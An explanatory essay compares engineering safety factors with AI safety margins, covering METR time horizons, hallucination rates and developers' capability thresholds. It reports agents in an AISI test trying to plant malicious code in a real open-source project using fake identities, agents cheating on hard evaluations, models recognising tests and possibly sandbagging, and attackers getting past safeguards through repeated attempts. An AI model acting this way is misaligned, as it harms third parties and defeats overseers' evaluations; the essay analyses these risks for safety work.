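The 24 successful flights before Challenger were therefore consistent with losing a Shuttle to its boosters on about one flight in 25. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle from any cause at about 1 in 100,000.

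### How the damage became acceptable

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that the people responsible for the joint mostly followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives. When they found unexpected damage, they analyzed it and judged the risk acceptable. Each judgment became the starting point for the next, so each new problem looked like a small step from what they had already accepted.

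The flight records fit her account well. NASA did not discuss the erosion on STS-2 in its readiness review for the following flight. After 41-B, reviewers accepted erosion up to the predicted maximum. After 51-C, Thiokol called a possible repeat "not desirable" but "acceptable". The damage on 51-B led Mulloy to impose a launch constraint, meant to stop flights until someone resolved the problem or justified continuing, but he waived it for every later flight. By then officials were asking whether new damage was within their "data base", meaning their previous experience from tests and flights. Since that experience included the burns they had already accepted, each one widened the range of damage they would accept next.

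Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex technologies, argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's emphasis on culture obscured managers' use of authority over engineers. The Rogers Commission also blamed managers more directly than Vaughan did. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

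The events of the evening before the launch support Perrow's view. Thiokol's engineers had not come to regard launching in such cold as normal, and they recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers then held a private discussion. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected, told the Rogers Commission that a senior manager, Jerry Mason, asked the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company reversed its recommendation.

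Vaughan's explanation still seems better for the years before that evening, when engineers as well as managers kept approving flights with damaged seals. Their earlier approvals also made the final objection harder to sustain. Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motors at Marshall, pointed out that the same Thiokol engineering organization had accepted the damage from the previous year's cold launch. Mason recalled that someone in the private discussion brought up the tests in which a ring still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it.

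## AI agents kept to tasks well within their ability

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In much of the work people give to agents, the main danger is that the agent simply fails at the task, for example by deleting the wrong records or writing code with a bug that nobody notices. A user can reduce this danger by derating the agent, which means giving it only tasks far easier than the hardest ones it can manage. The ratio of capacity (the difficulty at which the agent starts to fail) to demand (the difficulty of the tasks it receives) then works much like a factor of safety.

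*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) listed safety reserves among four engineering strategies that might carry over to machine learning, along with inherently safe design, safe failure and procedural safeguards. A follow-up, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), defined a reserve as either a ratio or a difference, and applied it to the mismatch between the data a model learns from and the data it later meets. Suppose the best possible model for a new hospital would misdiagnose 4% of patients, and the model in use misdiagnoses 6%. The ratio is 1.5 and the difference is two percentage points. A cautious designer would try to keep the largest such ratio or difference small across all the hospitals the model might serve. This kind of reserve is measured in errors, whereas derating an agent requires a scale of task difficulty.

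### Capacity in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, supplied one. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, rated each task by how long it takes a skilled person. The method has four steps:

1. Professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An agent attempts the same tasks, now usually six times each.
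3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

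The 50% horizon is the easiest to estimate, but few users would accept an agent that fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. The 2025 figures below are METR's measurements, some taken from a forum user's compilation, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
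| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |

Horizons have grown quickly since then. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Less than three months later, its successor reached about 12 hours. In November 2026, METR published results from new tasks, some far longer, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper estimated a doubling time of seven months.

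### A constant chance of failure per minute

To choose a safe task length, a user needs to know how quickly an agent's success rate rises as tasks get shorter. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, with minutes measured by how long a person would take to do the same work.

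Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all 10-hour tasks completes a quarter of all 20-hour tasks. The 50% horizon behaves like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon).

Setting the chance of success to p and solving for the task length gives

horizon for p = 50% horizon × ln p ÷ ln 0.5.

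For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the 80% horizon is 10 × 0.223 ÷ 0.693, or about 3.2 hours. The 99% horizon is 10 × 0.01005 ÷ 0.693 = 0.145 hours, a little under 9 minutes. For 99% reliability, the agent's 50% horizon therefore has to be 69 times as long as the tasks it receives, and each further nine of reliability multiplies that factor by ten.

Aircraft can use a safety factor of 1.5 because metal fails much more predictably than agents do. If wings of one type vary in strength with a standard deviation of 3%, as in the earlier example of the 777, 99% of them will survive a load just 7% below the average breaking load. An agent's success rate changes more gradually with task length. Under Ord's model, halving the length of a task raises success only from 50% to 71%.

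The alternative to derating is to wait for better agents. A factor of 69 is about 6.1 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, an agent would reach 99% on 10-hour tasks about three and a half years after the first agent to reach 50%. At 3.6 months per doubling, the wait would be 22 months.

The model plausibly treats a long task as a chain of small steps in which failing any step fails the task, so the chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Under his model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise.

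The other ratios in the table are further from his prediction, and all three differ from it in the same direction. The human results fit even less well. People in METR's study succeeded on about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate predicts about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from their mistakes, though he noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

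### The trouble with 99%

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. It has a second parameter, k. A k of 1 is Ord's constant rate, and a lower k means that the rate falls with time. Ord accepted the result. His post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The horizon for p becomes

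50% horizon × (ln p ÷ ln 0.5)^(1/k).

A lower k makes an agent more reliable on very long tasks but less reliable on short ones, so a large reserve provides less protection. The next table applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The last column uses the kind of curve METR fits, adjusted so that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Required success | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
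|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 h | 1.5 h | 2 h |
| 90% | 1.5 h | 26 min | 47 min |
| 99% | 9 min | 31 s | 3 min |

The three curves agree exactly at 50% and roughly at 80%, but at 99% they give factors of 69, about 1,200 and about 200. The last two curves differed even more on the real data, where the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the other's. Ord called these horizons "deeply uncertain".

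More data of the same kind may not settle the matter. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that one can't tell from a curve like METR's whether the failure rate falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 1 hour for half of all tasks and 10 hours for the other half. The agent would complete 72% of one-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that gave 72% at one hour would give only 7% at eight. The failure rate would seem to fall with length, but only because the agent tends to fail the harder tasks early.

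Zhao avoids this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task, whatever the difficulty of that task. The curve for succeeding twice should therefore be one doubling of task length away from the curve for succeeding once. If the failure rate falls during a task, the gap should be at least that large. Zhao found no model with a gap clearly larger than one doubling. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the gap was clearly smaller, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task or that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. These conclusions depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and results from METR's newer data depend on how METR obtained the human times. Still, the falling failure rate that persuaded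 Ord now looks doubtful as a description of what happens within a task.

The differences between tasks matter more to users than the shape of the curve. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks near its 50% horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Zhao cites a similar result from Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). When an agent ran the same task repeatedly, all the runs had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if they were independent. Shortening a task may not help much if the agent always fails at that kind of task.

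A user with a repetitive job would do better to test the agent on that job, though showing with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 successes in a row. METR likewise says it doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

### Uncertain capacity and underestimated demand

Structural engineers base their calculations on the low end of a metal's strength. Doing the same for agents would limit them to much shorter tasks, because estimates of their capacity are so rough. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Under the constant-failure-rate model, its 99% horizon could be anywhere from about 5 minutes to nearly an hour. The interval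 was so wide because METR's older tasks had become too easy to distinguish the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

The times humans take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time barely changed, so METR's data are more reliable for measuring how fast capacity is growing than for measuring how much capacity an agent has.

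Users can also misjudge demand, just as a wing's designers can set its limit load too low. METR's times are for people new to the project, such as a recent hire or an outside contractor. An engineer who knows a program well might fix it in half an hour and assume the agent is getting a half-hour task. If a newcomer would need two hours, the demand is four times what the engineer thinks, and a supposed reserve of 69 is really about 17.

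The kind of work matters even more. METR's main tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is rarely true of real jobs. Its November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. OpenAI published figures on its own agents the same week in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models.

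Under Ord's model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should complete about 95% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's result was half that, though the comparison is rough because the agents may not have been the same. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) found an even larger discrepancy at 80% success. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in-house and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

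This doesn't make METR's horizons wrong. But an agent's horizon on self-contained software tasks is a poor guide to how much reserve it has when doing research or running an office, just as a wing's margin in a pull-up is a poor guide to how hard the airplane can land.

### Long jobs in short pieces

Most people who want 10 hours of work from an agent can't simply settle for nine minutes. They can divide the job into 69 pieces, each with a 99% chance of success. But if every piece has to be right, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

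0.99^69 = 50%,

which is where the agent started. Small tasks bring more reliability only if someone checks the work between them. Suppose a reviewer catches and fixes nine out of ten failures. Each piece then goes wrong 0.1% of the time, and the whole job succeeds 93% of the time. The price of the reserve is 69 reviews, much as the price of a stronger wing is extra weight on every flight.

A reviewer could save effort by concentrating on the steps that can do harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two had any outside effect. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Task length indicates how likely the agent is to fail but has little to do with how much harm a failure would do. A one-minute task that ends in a bank transfer may need a larger capability margin than a week of drafting.

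### Guessing past the limit

An agent given a task beyond its ability can stop and say so, or it can produce a confident wrong answer that looks like a success. The wrong answer gives no warning that the agent has failed, much as a steel joint can snap without first showing signs of strain.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions, to measure whether models decline questions they can't answer. Its main score penalizes wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model answers anyway when it can't answer correctly. This rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so even the newer model guessed on about half of the questions it couldn't answer.

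Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as about 2%, after an earlier version of the announcement had given 4.2%. OpenAI evidently counts something different from Artificial Analysis, which leaves out every question the model gets right. The Artificial Analysis rate therefore describes the model's behavior past the limit of its knowledge and doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user will get a false answer.

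Surplus knowledge helps a user who asks only easy questions, because the model then rarely has to guess. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in September, at 67%, and a main score of 43. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which is nearly three-quarters of the 33% it didn't get right. The most accurate model in the test therefore often guessed when it didn't know the answer, and a user who asked about something beyond its knowledge would usually not find that out from its answers.

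### Failures of conduct

In all these cases, the agent lacks the ability to do what the user wants. An agent can also do harm that it is able to avoid, which is a failure of conduct.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, came across a serious incident in July 2026 while testing how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that it had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Agents then acted against real people and organizations. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that, in the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Dunton (2026) adds in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that agents created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the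 code. AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behavior.

In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. The title indicates that AISI treats the attack as a problem of alignment, or whether a model acts as people intend, rather than a lack of skill. An agent able to attack a real project could also have left it alone, so more ability would probably not have prevented the attack.

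Derating can't remove a risk that doesn't depend on difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and also misbehaves on 3% of tasks of any length. On nine-minute tasks it would do what the user wanted 0.99 × 0.97 = 96% of the time. On one-minute tasks the figure would be just under 97%, and even shorter tasks couldn't raise it above 97%. Dividing a 10-hour job into 69 pieces could increase the risk of misbehavior. If the 3% applied separately to each piece, the agent would get through all the pieces without misbehaving only 12% of the time.

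Task difficulty seems to affect agents' conduct in some settings. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI and other risks, quotes METR's finding that "Agents routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". An agent that can easily complete a task honestly has less to gain from cheating, so keeping it well within its ability may reduce this kind of misconduct. No one has yet measured how large the effect is, and until someone does, a user would be unwise to rely on surplus ability to protect against misconduct.

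### Safety benchmarks that rise with capability

The distinction between ability and conduct is relevant to a well-known complaint about AI safety research, that benchmarks presented as measures of safety may really measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, tested this across dozens of models. The researchers combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score, then calculated how closely that score correlated with results on each safety benchmark. They also compared the safety results with the computing power used in training. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

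Such results support the advice, described in the first section, that a measure of safety should not simply rise with capability. That advice makes good sense for deciding which research deserves credit or money, but it is much less convincing as a rule for measuring hazards. When harm comes from failing at a task, a more capable agent is safer on that task, so a benchmark of such failures should correlate with capability, just as a test of bridge strength should give different results for steel and cardboard. A high correlation is a reason for suspicion when the benchmark is meant to measure conduct, because a model may score well by understanding what the examiners want. When the danger comes from what a model can do, such as helping to make weapons, greater capability increases the danger.

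Even for failures caused by incompetence, the safety margin depends on both the agent's capacity and the difficulty of its tasks. A benchmark score measures only capacity, on a fixed set of tasks, and users tend to assign harder tasks as agents improve. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon rises from 2 hours to 10 while its users move from 10-minute tasks to 2-hour ones. The benchmark would show a fivefold improvement, but the reserve would fall from a factor of 12 to a factor of 5, and under Ord's model the failure rate would rise from about 6% to 13%.

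Some measures reported since 2024 would probably pass the test in *Safetywashing*, including the hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 knew more of the answers than GPT-6 Astra but guessed more often when it didn't know. But Ren and colleagues warned that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, and the hallucination rate shows why. A program that declined every question would score zero, and in September 2026 the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

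## AI capability thresholds with a safety buffer

An AI model can also do great harm by succeeding at a task, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. More ability then means more danger, so the model's dangerous ability becomes the demand, like the load on a wing, instead of the capacity. The capacity is now the strength of the safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous answers, checks on who may use the model, and security that stops thieves from copying it.

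Nobody has a good way to measure the strength of all these safeguards together, so developers set capability thresholds instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Developers treat ordinary safeguards as strong enough for any model below the threshold, so a model's distance from it serves as the margin of safety. Because tests are imprecise and models improve quickly, a careful developer acts before a model's measured ability reaches the threshold, leaving a gap called a safety buffer.

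### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic once put a number on this gap. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic also had to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of other improvements. Just before the next test, a new model could therefore have four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and it would still need

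6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times

as much again to reach the threshold. By coincidence, this is the factor of safety for aircraft.

A buffer in compute can also be read as a length of time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace a sixfold buffer would last

ln 6 ÷ ln 9 = 0.82 years,

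or nearly ten months. If progress became twice as fast, which the policy counts as 81-fold growth in a year, the same buffer would last less than five months.

The weak point was that nobody could say how much effective compute a model would need to acquire the abilities the thresholds described. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of updates that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques couldn't give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It dropped the sixfold figure that month. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly.

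Structural engineers usually ask for a larger safety factor when they are unsure of a load or a material, but Anthropic responded to its uncertainty by removing the factor. Its excuse was reasonable, since a number that nobody can check may create false confidence, but a stated number also lets outsiders notice when a company reduces it. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a model without stronger safeguards to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and two people could easily disagree about whether a model met that requirement.

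### The policies in late 2026

Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can replace the rare specialists needed to design new kinds. The third applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. The fourth applies to models that could automate or dramatically speed up research, especially AI research.

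The policy sets no numerical buffers. Instead, it calls for "a strong argument" that the risk is low, and it separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level.

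Anthropic may still pause voluntarily. In November 2026 it activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story. At the end of that month it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This resembles restricting how an airplane may fly while engineers check its strength. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants to slow development but calls pausing it infeasible and undesirable. The company's unreleased models can therefore keep gaining ability, and withholding them from the public doesn't remove the risks of using them internally.

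Google still uses a buffer but does not quantify it. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the company's main thresholds critical capability levels. Below each one, Google sets an alert threshold to warn it if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the buffer looks too small, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. In April 2026 it also added tracked capability levels, which cover significant risks that could appear before the severe ones.

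This method is closer to damage tolerance than to the safety factor of 1.5. Google has to retest a model before its capabilities can grow from the alert threshold to the critical level, much as inspectors have to recheck a structure before a crack becomes dangerous. In both cases, the size of the margin depends on how fast the capabilities or the crack can grow.

Google may also move the alert threshold in the other direction when a model reaches it, if it decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant. This is sensible if the old threshold was too cautious, but it could also repeat the mistake of the Challenger reviews, in which officials kept widening the range of damage they would accept. Google could guard against this by publishing, before a model reaches the threshold, what evidence would justify moving it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,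 an outside review, calls the new version an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. Reaching High is therefore an early warning for Critical, but OpenAI doesn't say how far apart the two levels are. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum analysis, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability.

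In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It reached this conclusion within days of receiving the test results.

Developers create a buffer when they act as soon as they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose tests put a model at 60 on an ability scale, give or take 15, and the threshold is 70. The developer would strengthen its safeguards now because the true score could be as high as 75, just as a careful engineer designs for the high end of an uncertain load. This rule allows for errors in the test, but not for growth in ability afterward. It also depends on how good the tests are. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming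 harder and more subjective.

### What the European margin must cover

The European Union asks for a margin by name. Developers can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the chapter on safety and security, signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for limits, changes and uncertainties in:

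- the source of the risk, for example because a model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have been wrong before;
- the safeguards, which people might circumvent, switch off or subvert.

Aircraft engineers have argued for decades about what the 1.5 factor covers, so it helps that the Code states in advance what its margin covers. However, the Code doesn't specify the margin's size. It requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk, so each developer can choose a number or leave the margin unquantified.

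*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman et al., 2025) similarly recommends thresholds with enough margin to absorb uncertainty about the risk and about how well safeguards reduce it. It also recommends that developers measure increases in risk against a suitable base case. If a developer compares each model with the previous year's, every model may seem to add only a little danger while the total keeps growing. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for new weapons by suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

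Comparing a model with its competitors creates a similar problem. Google's framework says that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This may be true of any one release, but if every developer relies on this argument, their models can together create a large risk that no developer attributes to its own model.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found AI companies' safety frameworks vague about how much risk is too much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. The researchers say thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could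 appear unexpectedly.

These scores describe what companies had written by 2025, before the latest versions, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The scores are also low partly because of the standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules. To address this, Stelling and colleagues combined the best commitment any company had made on each criterion. Together, these commitments would score 54% overall but only 39% for analyzing and evaluating risk, the part that includes thresholds, so copying the best competitor wouldn't help as much there.

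*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes a different kind of early warning. Testers would look for the simpler skills that a dangerous ability requires, rather than estimate how far a model is from the ability itself. A model that lacks one of these skills also lacks the dangerous ability, and testers don't need a precise scale to see this. The method would give a margin in steps, but it wouldn't show how quickly a model might take the remaining steps. Experts would also first have to agree on which skills are necessary.

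### A six-month buffer that shrinks

A simple way to choose the size of a buffer is to decide how much warning time is needed and multiply it by the recent pace of progress. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of general ability into one score. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A six-month buffer would therefore be

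14 × 0.5 = 7 points.

No developer has set a threshold on this index, but suppose one were set at 176. When the record was 169, the buffer would have been 7 points. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174, according to *The Epoch Brief*. That release alone would have used 5 of the 7 points, and the remaining 2 would last less than two months at the old pace.

The earlier record belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Anthropic's step up from its previous best model must have been at least 5 points. When ability rises in steps like this, a buffer has to be larger than the biggest step a developer might take between two tests, so average growth is a poor guide to its size. Developers usually test a new model before release, so they may still catch one that jumps over the threshold, but they might not have stronger safeguards ready.

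The buffer also shrinks if the pace itself changes:

| Pace of progress | How long 7 points last |
|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 6 months |
| 28 points a year | 3 months |
| 42 points a year | 2 months |
| 98 points a year | 26 days |

The last row assumes a sevenfold increase, based on METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). METR analyzed OpenAI's figures on its base models' loss, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, here the company's own code. The loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

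A sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean a sevenfold change in ability, and the data come from one company. Epoch's index hadn't risen nearly that fast by September. The two middle rows are more plausible. For example, METR's time horizons once doubled every seven months and now double about every 3.6 months. A six-month buffer based on the old rate would last about three months at the new one.

Developers also need time to respond. If a company tests every six months and needs another three to strengthen its safeguards, its buffer has to cover nine months of growth:

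14 × 9 ÷ 12 = 10.5 points.

If the pace doubles, that becomes 21 points. An engineer can make a similar mistake by setting a wing's limit load from past flights and then selling the airplane to someone who flies it harder.

One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI progress to become twice as fast, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Progress would then accelerate as models approached the threshold, so a buffer based on past growth would be too small. The faster pace would also shorten the buffers for weapons and sabotage by bringing those abilities sooner. Anthropic acknowledges this danger in its policy and says the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

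### When tests miss ability

A wing's breaking load hardly depends on who runs the test, but a model's score depends heavily on what testers do with it. Better instructions, tools or more computing time can all raise it. Suppose a model completes a difficult step in 10% of attempts. Someone who can try ten times and recognize a correct result will succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%.

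In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, including taking the best of several attempts. It thought the tests were unlikely to have underestimated those abilities by much. Outsiders may also find better ways to use a model after its release, so the demand on the safety margin can grow without any change to the model.

Developers can address this by testing harder and adding an allowance for what they missed. Google tries to give its models suitable tools and extra computing power during tests, and acknowledges that other people may try much harder than its testers to bring out dangerous abilities. But the allowance uses up part of the buffer. If testers underestimate a model by 3 points, a 7-point buffer leaves 4 points for growth, which would last about three and a half months at 14 points a year, or about seven weeks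 if the pace has doubled.

### Models that suspect a test

Testers must also consider whether a model behaves differently because it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety, had already warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities might go undetected.

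AISI's figure comes from tests of conduct, and a model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily hide its abilities by deliberately doing worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but it lists stronger covert abilities and greater awareness of tests among the possible flaws in its assessment.

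Dropping the cases in which a model voices suspicion that it is being tested doesn't solve the problem. If the model voiced suspicion in 96% of 500 cases, only 20 would remain. Even if it behaved well in all 20, it could still misbehave up to about 14% of the time when unsuspecting, at 95% confidence. It might also have been suspicious in those 20 cases without saying so.

Evidence from ordinary work is harder to distort. To judge whether its models can speed up AI research, Google may look at how much they already speed up its own research. A model hiding this ability would have to work badly every day, and its users would probably treat it as a poor product and try to improve it. This approach works only for abilities that people use legitimately, so there is no comparable record for building weapons.

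### Attackers and the weakest point

Attackers search for weak points in a model's safeguards, whereas a gust hits a weak part of a wing only by chance. Suppose the safeguards work against 19 out of 20 kinds of dangerous request. If people chose among them at random, the safeguards would hold 95% of the time. But an attacker who keeps looking will eventually find the kind that gets through, so the 95% figure is a poor measure of protection against that attacker.

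Building codes usually assume that load and strength are independent, but attackers deliberately put the heaviest load on the weakest point and repeat whatever does the most damage.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that skilled attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, though success rates had been falling. If the attempts were independent, each would have a chance of

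1 − 0.5^(1/10) = 6.7%.

If safeguards stop 93% of single attempts, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts may do better than early ones.

Repeated attempts give defenders an advantage that aircraft designers lack, because defenders can notice failed attacks. Suppose a monitor detects one failed attempt in five and blocks the attacker. The chance of success within ten attempts then falls from 50% to about 25%, unless the attacker can easily return under another name. Developers can also repair a weakness after someone finds it, without a physical recall.

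Several layers of safeguards also help. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. But if whatever defeats one layer also defeats the others, one in ten still gets through. Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the most optimistic estimate, and an attacker has an incentive to look for an approach that defeats them all. Bengio and colleagues recommend using layers but acknowledge that every current technique has flaws.

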